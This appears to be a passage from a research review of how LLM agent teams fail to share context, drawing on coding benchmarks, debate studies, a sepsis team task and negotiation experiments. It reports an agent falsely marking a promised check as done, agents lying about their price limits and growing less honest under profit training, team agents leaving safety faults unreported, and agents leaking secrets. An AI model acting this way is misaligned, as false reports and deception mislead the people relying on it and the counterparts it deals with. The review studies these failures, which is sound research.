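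### Losses that the sender's beliefs do not explain

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026), Shi, Hussing and colleagues returned to the maze task and restricted what agents could send. In one version an agent could only name its preferred next move, and in another it gave a probability for each possible move. They first used a simpler problem to show why the format matters.

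Alice and Bob must decide whether the answer to a question is more likely yes or no. Three hidden values, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob sees *b*₂. The probability of yes is

*p* = 0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. Then *p* is 0.45, and the better answer is no. The agents speak in turn, starting with Alice:

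| Speaker | Probability of yes, if they exchange probabilities | Answer, if they exchange only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

When Bob reports 0.55, Alice can infer that *b*₂ is −1 and correct her estimate. But Bob would have said yes for either value of *b*₂, so Alice learns nothing from his answer alone, and both agents remain wrong. With these weights, exchanging only answers leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time, even if Alice and Bob reason perfectly and know exactly which variables the other has seen.

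Language models gained much less from probabilities in the maze, because the ones they stated were unreliable and often no more useful than moves given without them. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to correct the stated probabilities so that they better matched how often each move was right. With this correction, average success after four rounds at least doubled for all four models tested. Part of the gain came from the fact that the right move was down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, replacing any preference for up or left with equal odds on down and right worked about as well as the trained correction.

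GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano almost never solved a maze even when each agent received its partner's full previous response, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent of the mazes when it had the complete map. Shi and colleagues suggest that long or noisy messages are hard to use. The responses may also have left out facts the partner needed. The strategy that gave GPT-5 and Claude 4 perfect scores on the shape puzzle therefore does not work for every model and task.

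### What the experimenters recorded about agents' views of their partners

*EnactToM* asked its household teams what the others knew, but in most of the joint tasks described here, researchers have to infer an agent's view of its partner from messages and results. HiddenBench asks each agent to justify its vote, but the justification concerns the choice of option, not what the other agents have seen. Chu and Shen recorded exactly which facts reached the receiver, but not why a sender had left one out. Davidson and colleagues worked from the conversations, as did Cadet and colleagues, who guessed at the non-sharing agents' beliefs from their behavior.

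*Sanzaru* and the study of costless help come closer, since their agents write private reasoning before they act. If an agent wrote in its reasoning that its teammate had already seen the light on the bomb, a researcher could check this against what the teammate had received. Yadav and colleagues mainly searched the private reasoning for decisions to withhold information, which suited their question.

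The simulator behind the block-building experiments also separates private reasoning from public messages. In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) used it to test 15 models and found that stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to better coordination. One model judged whether each director's private reasoning correctly identified the missing blocks. Another judge, for "mind modeling", rated how well the director's public message fitted what the group already knew. If a message leaves out a block and gets a low rating, the rating does not show whether the director thought the builder knew about that block. The private reasoning might show this, but the directors wrote it freely and may not have mentioned the builder's knowledge.

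## Failed runs of agent teams, read and classified

Researchers also look for the causes of failure by reading transcripts. They collect failed runs, describe what happened in each, sort the descriptions into categories, and have people or a language model label more runs with those categories. If raters working separately give the same run the same label, the category definitions are clear enough to use.

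Raters can agree on a label and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a coding agent renames a function without telling its partner, and the partner's code breaks. Every rater may call this a communication failure, but the agent may have thought its partner had seen the change, or it may not have considered its partner at all. Over-attribution is especially hard to find in a transcript because it usually shows up as something left unsaid.

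Reading only failures also makes it hard to tell a harmful mistake from a harmless one. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model read 500 agent debates that ended with the right answer. The model found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them.

### Two programmers, two copies of the code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent received a description of one new feature and its own copy of the code. It could not see its partner's description or edits, but it could send messages, which the partner received at its next step. The two features were always compatible, though they usually required changes to the same stretch of code. At the end, a program merged the agents' work and ran the tests for both features.

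A single GPT-5 agent that built both features passed 315 of the 652 tasks, while two GPT-5 agents with one feature each passed 183. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 307 alone and 168 in pairs. (Khatua and colleagues report a paired rate of 25 percent for both models, but these counts come to 28 and 26 percent.) The paired agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly change the success rate.

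To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | What it covers | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent has clearly communicated what it is doing, and the other acts as if it were not doing it | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent does not do what it promised, or the pair never sets up promises that a partner can check | 32% |
| Communication | The agents do not share information, intentions or answers effectively | 26% |

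These shares are rough, and the order of the three causes is uncertain, because even in a random sample of 50, an observed 42 percent is compatible with a true share of about 29 to 56 percent. Khatua and colleagues also had GPT-5 label visible symptoms, such as duplicated work and unanswered questions, and its labels matched human ones in 48 of 50 runs. They assigned the causes by hand, because causes require more interpretation, and they give no agreement figure for them.

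### Told, and still overlooked

In an expectation failure, one agent has already explained its work, and the other "still treats the situation as if that work is not being done". The information is in the shared record, but the receiver fails to use it. Despite the name, this definition nearly rules out over-attribution, which begins with something the sender hasn't explained.

One exchange, which Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also quotes, shows the difference. Two agents were adding data types to the same file. Agent A was responsible for GUIDs, a common kind of identifier. A told agent B that its pattern for recognizing them included the surrounding curly braces, then warned that adding the GUID type to B's copy of the file as well "WILL create a merge conflict!" B answered that it would add "the COMPLETE section", including A's type. B's version of the pattern,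 which lacked the braces, survived the merge, and the GUID tests failed.

A had told B about both the braces and the risk of overlap, so A did not over-attribute knowledge to B. B had also shared its plan. B may have thought that two copies of the same section would merge cleanly, which would be a mistake about the merging software, not about what A knew. Khatua and colleagues suggest another explanation for such failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, and an agent working on a separate copy can't check its partner's reports, so it may carry on as if it had never received them.

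Over-attribution doesn't explain the commitment failures any better. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later marked it as done, but the code was missing after the merge. The agent's report was false regardless of what it believed its partner knew.

That leaves the communication failures, about 13 of the 50 runs, and some of those are plainly not cases of unshared context. In Khatua and colleagues' example, one agent asks "Which approach would you prefer?" and never gets an answer. A case study in the same paper is closer to a case of unshared context. Two agents each had to add an option to a function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages and other text. Agent 1's option, `case_sensitive`, was supposed to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. Agent 2 then added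 both options and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default.

Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should match an existing filter, but it never confirmed the value with its partner. It may have thought the value was obvious, but when agent 2 put the wrong value in a message, agent 1 did not correct it. If agent 1 had only assumed that its partner knew the right value, it should have noticed the contradiction. The instructions may also have steered the conversation, since they told both agents to share exact line ranges and did not mention values.

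Khatua and colleagues used a separate judge to count faulty messages, meaning those with repetition, unanswered questions or false claims. They told the judge not to treat "visibility confusion" as an error in itself, giving the example of agents on separate branches that can't see each other's changes. That rule is sensible if the aim is to find bad conversation, but the count might leave out messages in which an agent writes as though its partner could see its code.

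### Human pairs and newer agents

Khatua and colleagues added a comparison with people to the version of their paper for an October 2026 conference. Pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents. So a pair can succeed with the work divided this way. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time.

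People are prone to the illusion of transparency too, so the bias doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of work from succeeding. The developers may have made up for it by asking and checking more, or they may have been better at merging code. The new version also combines broken commitments and wrong expectations into one category and adds another for difficulty with version-control tools. The choice of categories evidently affects which cause looks most common.

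Newer agents do much better. In May 2026, the project published results for GPT-5.5 on nearly the full set of tasks in CooperBench (2026):

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| Two agents share changes through git, a version-control program | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and scratchpad | 390 of 636 (61%) |

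The gap between one agent and an ordinary pair was 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and has since shrunk to about 5. Part of the improvement may come from git, which let each agent fetch its partner's changes, so less of the work was private. But in 32 percent of the git pairs, the agents copied from each other until only one of the two features was left, and both submitted identical code.

The shared scratchpad seems to matter more. On a 50-task subset, the lead-and-member team passed 31 tasks with every component, but only 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Removing any other component hurt performance less. These results fit the idea that agents share too little unless they have an obvious place to write things down, but the scratchpad may equally have helped them plan.

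CooperBench's May and June results point to different causes for the remaining failures. In the May results, most failed runs produced code that did not apply or would not load, and CooperBench concludes that the bottleneck is integration rather than implementation. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), published in June, a language model read five failures of a different GPT-5.5 team and attributed four to features that an agent had left out or only half built. Much of the disagreement is probably due to how the teams worked. In the June experiments, the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, so the two did not have to merge separate versions.

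Across 28 pairs of features, agents that took turns never broke a feature that a lone agent could build, whereas agents that worked in parallel broke seven. But on 14 pairs of closely connected features, agents that took turns passed only five, the same number as a lone agent. The most common failure was that the second agent broke the first one's feature, even though it could see the first agent's code.

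The researchers then had each agent leave a small test that later agents had to keep passing. This raised the number of successes from 5 to 8 of the 14 pairs, and in all three additional successes the first feature now survived. Plausibly, the second agent had been able to see from the code what the first agent wrote, but not which behavior had to stay the same. The first agent could easily assume this was clear from the code. However, the test also made the second agent check its work, which could have helped even if it already understood the requirement. On another 14 pairs, where this failure did not occur, the tests did not improve the results.

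### Debates in which everyone reads everything

In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues published a classification of a much larger collection of failures. Teams of three to seven agents, all running on open-weight models, answered questions or wrote code over several rounds. In most tasks, the agents answered separately in the first round and saw each other's answers, confidence and explanations in later rounds. GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labeling on 3,211 failed runs, and each run could receive several labels.

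The most common problem was failure to correct a mistake, which occurred in 94.9 percent of the runs, followed by flawed group decisions, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4 percent. Communication failures occurred in only 456 runs, or 14 percent. Of these, Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in 29 and differing interpretations of the task or its terms in 98. By these figures, agents rarely fail because one of them keeps relevant information to itself.

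The categories account for part of this. Two labels outside the communication group also cover missing information:

| Label | Category | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor information sharing | Communication | 29 |
| Roles or access rights cause missing information or poor coordination | Coordination | 393 |
| Tool result or evidence ignored or not shared | Tool and evidence use | 300 |

Both of the larger labels cover other failures as well as missing information. An agent that receives a search result and ignores it counts the same as one that never passes the result on. If every run with any of the three labels involved unshared information, and no run had more than one of them, the total would be 722 runs, or 22 percent. The true figure is between 1 and 22 percent, which is too wide a range to conclude much from.

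The design of the debates probably matters more than the labels. The agents usually had the same question and read each other's explanations, so they had little private context that they could wrongly assume the others shared. In *CooperBench*, by contrast, each agent had a feature description and a set of edits that its partner couldn't see. Pitre and colleagues point out that their collection doesn't fully cover software-development agents or agents that interact mainly through files and memory, where there would be the most opportunity for over-attribution.

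Differing interpretations could come from a related error, in which an agent assumes its reading of a question is the only one and doesn't state it. These differences were among the easier problems to correct in these debates. That makes sense when every agent has to explain its answer, because the explanation tends to reveal how the agent read the question.

#### How far to trust the labels

Three people labeled each of 200 failed runs. The overlap between their sets of detailed labels was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is respectable for a scheme with more than 20 labels. Agreement on single labels could be lower. Pitre and colleagues had a model check 304 debates for premature consensus twice, with almost the same definition each time, and the two passes agreed on 81 percent of the debates.

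The instructions to the labeler had a larger effect. For failed runs, the model had to give the main reasons something had gone wrong. For successful runs, it did not know the outcome and listed any error it could support with a quotation. It found communication errors in 34.6 percent of the successes and only 18.4 percent of comparable failures. Since better debates surely don't contain more bad communication, Pitre and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to minor problems that the prompt for failed runs didn't capture, and they interpret only large gaps between the two groups.

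The earlier *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures more broadly. According to Pitre and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 runs from seven agent frameworks and traces failures to system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Over-attribution would fall under misalignment between agents, a category that also includes nearly every other kind of failure between two agents.

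### Problems left to someone else

An agent may also say nothing about a problem because it considers the problem someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and in a transcript it can look just like over-attribution. A programmer who doesn't report a fault they see may think the manager already knows, or that finding such faults is the manager's job.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with experiments as well as transcripts. In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a project manager divided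 it among eight programmers, who could not message each other.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so more capable models did not have larger gaps in general.

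Srinivasan and colleagues looked in the transcripts for two points at which responsibility could lapse. A programmer with one module to write might never run the complete program, and so never discover that it misses patients. Or it might discover the problem but ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. Agents in teams were less likely than lone agents to check the whole system, and less likely to act on a problem they found. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that these lapses account for a substantial part of the gap.

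Their interventions help to separate this explanation from over-attribution. If programmers had stayed silent mainly because they thought the manager already knew, requiring them to report every safety concern to the manager should have helped. That requirement did not close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped partially with two models. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

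A duty to report can't help a programmer who has never run the full program and so has nothing to report. These results therefore don't exclude over-attribution among programmers who did see the problem, though they suggest it was not the main cause. The private reasoning of programmers who saw a fault and kept quiet might show whether they thought the manager already knew or thought the fault lay outside their own module.

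The same explanation may apply to the coding pairs. Each agent in an ordinary pair had its own feature, and neither had the job of making the merged program work. The GPT-5.5 teams with a lead gave one agent that job, and they passed 61 percent of the tasks, compared with 51 percent for ordinary pairs. The teams with a lead also had the scratchpad and the task list, so the difference can't be attributed to the lead alone.

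## Negotiation and confidential information

An agent that bargains for someone is often supposed to keep facts to itself, whereas the programmers and debaters described above shared a goal and were usually at fault if they withheld a relevant fact. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell on behalf of about seventy people, and in a week the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, recount this experiment and give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would go as high as $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use it to push up the price.

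If the buyer's agent never mentions the $1,000, its silence is almost no evidence of whether it thinks the seller knows the figure. An agent that wrongly believed the seller already knew the figure would have no reason to mention it, and neither would an agent that was keeping it secret.

### What the error would look like in a bargain

Better evidence has to come from what agents offer and say. The buyer's agent might open at $950 because it assumes the seller knows the buyer's $1,000 limit and will hold out for nearly all of it. That offer makes sense only if the seller does know the limit. The agent might also accuse the seller of bad faith for asking $1,100, although the seller couldn't have known that the price was out of reach. Or it might raise its offer from $500 to $600 in return for faster delivery but never mention delivery, so the seller sees only an extra $100 and waits for more.

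All of these have other explanations. Some agents bargain badly, and indignation can be a tactic. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 turned down an offer of 25, saying it was below cost. Anyone who saw only the messages might think the seller was annoyed by a hopeless offer. But in its private explanation, the seller calculated that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6 and decided to push for more. The buyer, GPT-5.1, concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a last offer of 26. The seller rejected that too, and both lost a profitable deal. The seller's claim misled the buyer because the buyer did not know the seller's cost, so over-attribution isn't needed to explain the failure.

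An agent's private reasoning is more useful than its tone because a researcher can compare the reasoning with what the other side knows, as the experimenters did with the human negotiators' estimates.

### Bargaining over groceries

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had agents bargain over ten everyday goods such as rice, soap and bottled water. Each agent had a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Five models each played against a copy of themselves, with 80 negotiations in each of four conditions:

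| Condition | What the agents know about each other's reservation price | What their prompts add about the other's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Each knows the exact price | Nothing |
| Buyer unaware | The seller knows the exact price, the buyer only a range | The seller learns that the buyer has only a range; the buyer learns nothing about the seller's knowledge |
| Seller unaware | The buyer knows the exact price, the seller only a range | The buyer learns that the seller has only a range; the seller learns nothing about the buyer's knowledge |
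| Both unaware | Each knows only a range | Each learns that the other has only a range |

GPT-5.2 then read the messages, with both reservation prices in view, and rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An agent that withholds information without misleading anyone gets 2 for honesty, and one that misleads without technically lying gets 1. For credulity, 2 means that the agent evaluates claims critically, and 3 that it tends to trust them. The ranges below cover the averages of the five models:

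| Condition | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer unaware | Seller 1.04 to 1.25 | Buyer 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Seller unaware | Buyer 1.01 to 1.26 | Seller 2.35 to 2.69 |
| Both unaware | Seller 0.96 to 1.35, buyer 1.45 to 1.81 | Seller 1.73 to 2.05, buyer 1.44 to 1.88 |

The agents also lied about their limits. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, Claude Opus 4.7 as the seller said it couldn't go below $2.30, when its true reservation price was $1.32. This lie would be pointless if the buyer knew the seller's real limit, so the low honesty scores are fair evidence that agents did not generally assume the other side knew their limits. However, the agents were told in their prompts that the other side had only a range. An agent may act on a plain statement like that and still lose track of who knows what during a long job. Liars can also have the illusion of transparency. In experiments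 by Gilovich and colleagues, people who lied overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

The same seller wrote privately that it was lowering its price to $2.85 "to signal real movement while still anchoring high". Its message offered to "come down to $2.85 for you", so the buyer could see the concession but had to guess how much it meant. The record doesn't show whether the buyer took it as intended.

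Incentives also affect how much an agent hides. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximize its profit as a seller, its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the training method.

#### Why the better-informed side did worse

In all five models, agents that knew both reservation prices took the smaller share of the gain from a deal, although theory predicts that they would take most of it. When only the buyer was unaware, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70 percent of the available gain and the informed sellers took 29 percent.

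Over-attribution might contribute to this. A seller that acted as though the buyer also knew both prices would probably aim for an even split, which is roughly what agents reached in the full-information condition, and so would fail to use its advantage. Over-attribution less easily explains why the seller ended up so far below half.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moves toward an extreme opening price from the uninformed side. In one negotiation over bottled water, the buyer knew that the seller would accept $3.03 and opened at $3.50. The seller, which was given only a range, opened at $4.75, just under the buyer's real limit of $4.88. They settled at $4.10, which gave the seller 58 percent of the gain. Perhaps knowing the other side's limit makes an agent reluctant to go beyond it, a restraint that an uninformed agent lacks.

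Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in simulated car sales with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had such a list. The first price either side proposed predicted the final agreement much better than the agents' priorities did. Sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. They might have assumed that buyers knew what the sellers wanted in exchange, but they might also have just been accommodating.

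Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to plan each offer as a trade, with something to give and something to ask for. This did not make the final agreements more efficient. But the requirement applied to the agents' reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether explaining a concession to the other side would have helped.

### Changing only what an agent believes the other knows

The grocery experiment comes close to isolating this belief. The seller knows the same two prices in the full-information and buyer-unaware conditions, but in the buyer-unaware condition it is also told that the buyer has only a range. The seller sets its opening price before seeing anything from the buyer, so a systematic difference in opening prices would have to come from this added information. If sellers assume by default that buyers know their costs, being told otherwise should make them open higher.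 Miceli-Barone and colleagues do not report opening prices, and their judge did not rate honesty in the full-information condition.

Buyers with only a range were more trusting when their prompts did not mention the seller's knowledge (credulity scores of 2.25 to 2.58) than when they learned that the seller also had only a range (1.44 to 1.88). This difference can't be attributed to the buyers' prompts alone, because the sellers' actual knowledge also differed between these conditions, so the buyers were responding to different messages.

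Erdogan and colleagues ran an auction that comes closer. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, at the same time and without talking. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next two, and so on, as long as the bid covers the asking price. In the basic version, everyone sees how the buyers rank by what the item is worth to them and how the sellers rank by cost, but not the exact numbers. In another version, the sellers also see the numbers, the buyers don't, and everyone knows this. A buyer then has the same facts about the market as before, but also knows that the sellers can see what the item is worth to it. Because there is only one round and no messages, a systematic change in the buyer's bid would have to come from that knowledge.

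In all four models tested, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only they had the numbers and fell when only the buyers did. The buyers may have bid differently because they knew the sellers could see their limits, or the sellers may have used the numbers to set better prices. Erdogan and colleagues report the shares and the total gains but not each side's prices, so readers can't tell the two effects apart.

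In the main auctions, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realized 94.6 percent of the possible gains when they had only the rankings, but 64.1 percent when every agent also had all the numbers, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. Revealing the numbers changes both what an agent knows about the others and what the others know about it, so this comparison can't show which change made the agents more demanding.

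In Erdogan and colleagues' one-to-one bargaining, when only one agent has both prices, it receives the same text as when both agents have them, and the text doesn't indicate who else has seen the prices. As in HiddenBench, nothing in the agent's context would correct it if it wrongly assumed that both sides had the same information.

### Telling one colleague and not another

Organizations often need an agent to share a fact with one colleague and keep it from another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 invented workplace scenarios, each involving three to five agents. In one, a manager, a finance officer and a human resources officer plan layoffs, and the human resources officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. Every agent receives a list of facts it may share, a list it must keep secret, and a guide to the subjects each role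 is likely to know about. Agents can write to everyone or send private messages.

The table gives results with an ordinary prompt, except for the number of messages, which is averaged over all the prompts tested. Disclosure and inquiry scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Leaks per 100 private facts | Disclosure score | Inquiry score | Messages per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 47.0 |
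| GPT-5-nano | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 46.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 24.3 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 4.1 |

A leak occurs when an agent publicly reveals one of its secrets or when a colleague receives a fact it is not supposed to learn. With the ordinary prompt, 30.9 percent of scenarios contained at least one leak. The two models with the lowest leak rates also communicated the least, partly because they often failed to follow the required message format, so their low rates are poor evidence of discretion.

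YS and colleagues do not report separately how often agents withheld facts that others needed. Agents earn disclosure points both for sharing what they should and for keeping their secrets, so an agent with three facts of each kind scores 0.5 if it never speaks. An agent earns no points for sending the right fact through the wrong channel. The closest figure is the 15.5 percent of runs with the ordinary prompt in which agents acquired none of the information they needed, but this includes failures to ask and badly formatted messages as well as withholding.

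The low inquiry scores may make the agents look worse than they were. An agent gets credit only for facts it requests from the right colleague through the right channel, not for facts a colleague volunteers. GPT-5 agents scored only 0.22 for inquiry but typically received what they needed within the first few rounds, so much of the information probably arrived without a proper request. Volunteering information would suggest that agents didn't assume their colleagues already knew it, but their instructions listed the facts to share, so they may have followed the list without considering who knew what.

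The leaks aren't evidence of over-attribution either. Some may have been responses to pressure from probing questions, which YS and colleagues encouraged by writing hints about confidential matters into the agents' objectives.

In one version of the experiment, each agent kept a running record of what every colleague knew, did not know and wanted. In a published example, GPT-4o listed "pilot user cohort" both among the facts that two colleagues lacked and among the facts it had not yet shared, so the record is at least consistent on that point. Researchers could check such entries against what each colleague had seen, because the simulator stores every message and its recipients, but YS and colleagues scored only the agents' behavior.

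Keeping the record reduced GPT-4o's leaks from 9.2 to 2.7 per 100 private facts, but reduced GPT-5's only from 8.1 to 7.6. A checklist that did not ask GPT-5 to consider what its colleagues knew reduced its leaks to 3.8. The instructions for agents with the record also urged them to share permitted facts and recheck their messages for secrets, so the record may not be the only cause of GPT-4o's improvement.

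### Asking agents what the other side knows

A limited search of negotiation experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that asks agents what their counterpart knows and compares the answers with the truth. Researchers have instead measured beliefs about what the other side wants or what kind of bargainer it is. Cosentino and colleagues extracted agents' beliefs about the counterpart's preferences from their reasoning and scored them against the actual preferences. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) models a negotiator's beliefs about its opponent's hidden type. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) examined whether customers recognize an expert's incentive to cheat them.

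In bargaining, too, agents do not always act on the beliefs they state. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) reports that a small model trained to state its beliefs about an opponent's priorities learned to state them better than it learned to act on them. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations, and in 11 of these it recommended rejection in its own explanation. An experiment on over-attribution would therefore have to measure both beliefs and behavior.

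Such an experiment could work as follows. A seller's cost is $10, $12, $14 or $16, and the buyer knows only that all four are equally likely. Before each offer, the experimenter copies the conversation so far. In the seller's copy, the experimenter asks for the probability that the buyer would now guess the cost correctly, and in the buyer's copy, the experimenter asks for the guess. Neither answer enters the real negotiation. Over *n* negotiations, the seller's average overestimate at a given stage is

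(1/*n*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the probability the seller states in negotiation *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the buyer guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. The comparison has to be with the buyer's actual guesses, not with the 25 percent expected by chance, because a seller's offers really do reveal something about its cost.

A second part would change only whether the seller learns that the buyer has seen its cost, while a scripted buyer makes the same moves either way. The seller's estimates and its behavior could then be read together:

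| Seller's estimate when the buyer has not seen the cost | Seller's offers and messages in the two versions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Much the same | Over-attribution |
| Accurate | Much the same | The seller knows what the buyer lacks but does not use it |
| Accurate | Different | The seller takes the buyer's knowledge into account |

In some runs, the seller should have to infer from a log of opened files what the buyer has seen, since agents seem to do fairly well when told directly. The seller should also have one private fact that would benefit both sides if shared. For example, it might be unable to deliver before Friday, and the buyer could avoid a storage fee by knowing this. The seller has a good reason to hide its cost but none to hide the delivery date, so strategy would not explain a failure to mention the date.

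## Experiments that change what the agent is told or shown

Researchers have tried reminders, checklists, worked examples, longer reasoning and second readers, mostly to get better results, but which of these work is also evidence about why agents fail to write for readers who lack their context. If reminding an agent what its reader hasn't seen changes little but a more specific instruction helps, the agent probably had the knowledge and failed to apply it. If neither helps, the agent may be unable to write for an outsider at all.

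### A notice, a list of requirements and a rewrite

Jiang and colleagues took 256 points at which agents in their study had written a reply and had the same model write the reply again under six conditions, keeping the work up to that point the same. In one condition, the system prompt included a notice that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies, not its tool calls, outputs or notes. In another, a message at the moment of writing repeated this notice and listed what the reply must contain: an answer to the user's latest message, what the agent did, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and a definition of any name the user had not seen. In three others, the model wrote the reply in a new conversation, where it saw either the full record of its work or a list of results it had extracted.

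| Condition | Failed replies | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| Notice | 50% | 1.34 |
| Requirements | 43% | 1.07 |
| New conversation with full record | 47% | 1.37 |
| New conversation with list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| New conversation with full record and requirements | 42% | 1.16 |

Half the replies still failed, even though the notice directly contradicts the belief that defines over-attribution. The requirements helped more, although they didn't name any terms that needed defining. The agent had to work out which names were new to the user, so it must have been able to tell in the replies it repaired. This suggests that agents often fail to apply what they know about the reader, and that this is a bigger problem than not knowing what the reader has seen.

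The evidence for this is not conclusive. The 95 percent interval for the notice runs from a 5-point rise in failures to an 11-point fall, so the notice might help as much as the requirements appear to. The requirements also came right before the reply, while the notice came at the start of the context, which in a long job can be tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Jiang and colleagues did not test the notice alone right before the reply. Part of the improvement may also have come from the instruction to answer the latest message, which has nothing to do with what the reader knows.

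The models also responded differently. Claude Opus 5 failed on 23 of 32 replies by default, 27 of 32 with the notice and 17 of 32 with the requirements. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on 21, 14 and 17, so it may have been one of the models that needed the notice. Some of these differences are probably noise, because there were so few replies per model.

Moving agents to a new conversation made little difference by itself. This would suggest that being in the middle of the work was not the only reason they kept using their private labels. But the record they received was full of the same labels, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of habit.

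The best result came from having a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, revise the reply. It received the request, the work record and the finished reply, and rewrote the reply once under the same requirements. The failure rate fell from 52 to 36 percent. Five people then judged the original or the rewritten reply at 83 of these points without knowing which they were reading, and the share of failing verdicts was 52 percent for the originals and 32 percent for the rewrites. The second model had all the private context too, so a model with that context can still detect what the reader is missing. Perhaps an unexplained name is easier to spot in a finished draft than to avoid while writing. Jiang and colleagues did not have each model revise its own reply, so the benefit could come from the revision itself or from using a different model.

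Repeated sampling gives further evidence that agents can write usable replies. The researchers chose 100 points in jobs done by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At each point, they drew 16 replies under the default condition and 16 in a new conversation with the requirements.

| Replies drawn | At least one usable, default | At least one usable, with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
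| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

The model could therefore write a usable reply to nearly every request, so it doesn't generally lack the ability to write for an outsider. This is weaker evidence about what the model believed, because some samples may have avoided "R07" only by not mentioning that paper.

### Reminders to a character who knows less

Zhang varied how clearly the input stated that the model's character could not hear or understand what others had said. The leak in this table is the average net use of the hidden fact by 11 open-weight models, in percentage points above guessing.

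| Change to the input | Leak before | Leak after |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the speech as not understood, instead of listing the character's languages | 67 | 45 |
| Add a sentence that the character does not speak the language | 67 | 34 |
| Narrate that the character could not hear | 72 | 46 |
| Add a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand | 82 (foreign speech), 87 (unheard speech) | 62, 68 |
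| Show only what the character observes | 61 | 0 |

Most of these models could already answer correctly when asked what the character understood, so the extra sentences mostly repeated what they could infer. Stating it more plainly still helped, which fits a failure to apply knowledge. The benefit depended on the kind of fact. In the second set of scenes, adding a written rule to a flag reduced the leak of private messages by 38 points but the leak of foreign speech by only 4.

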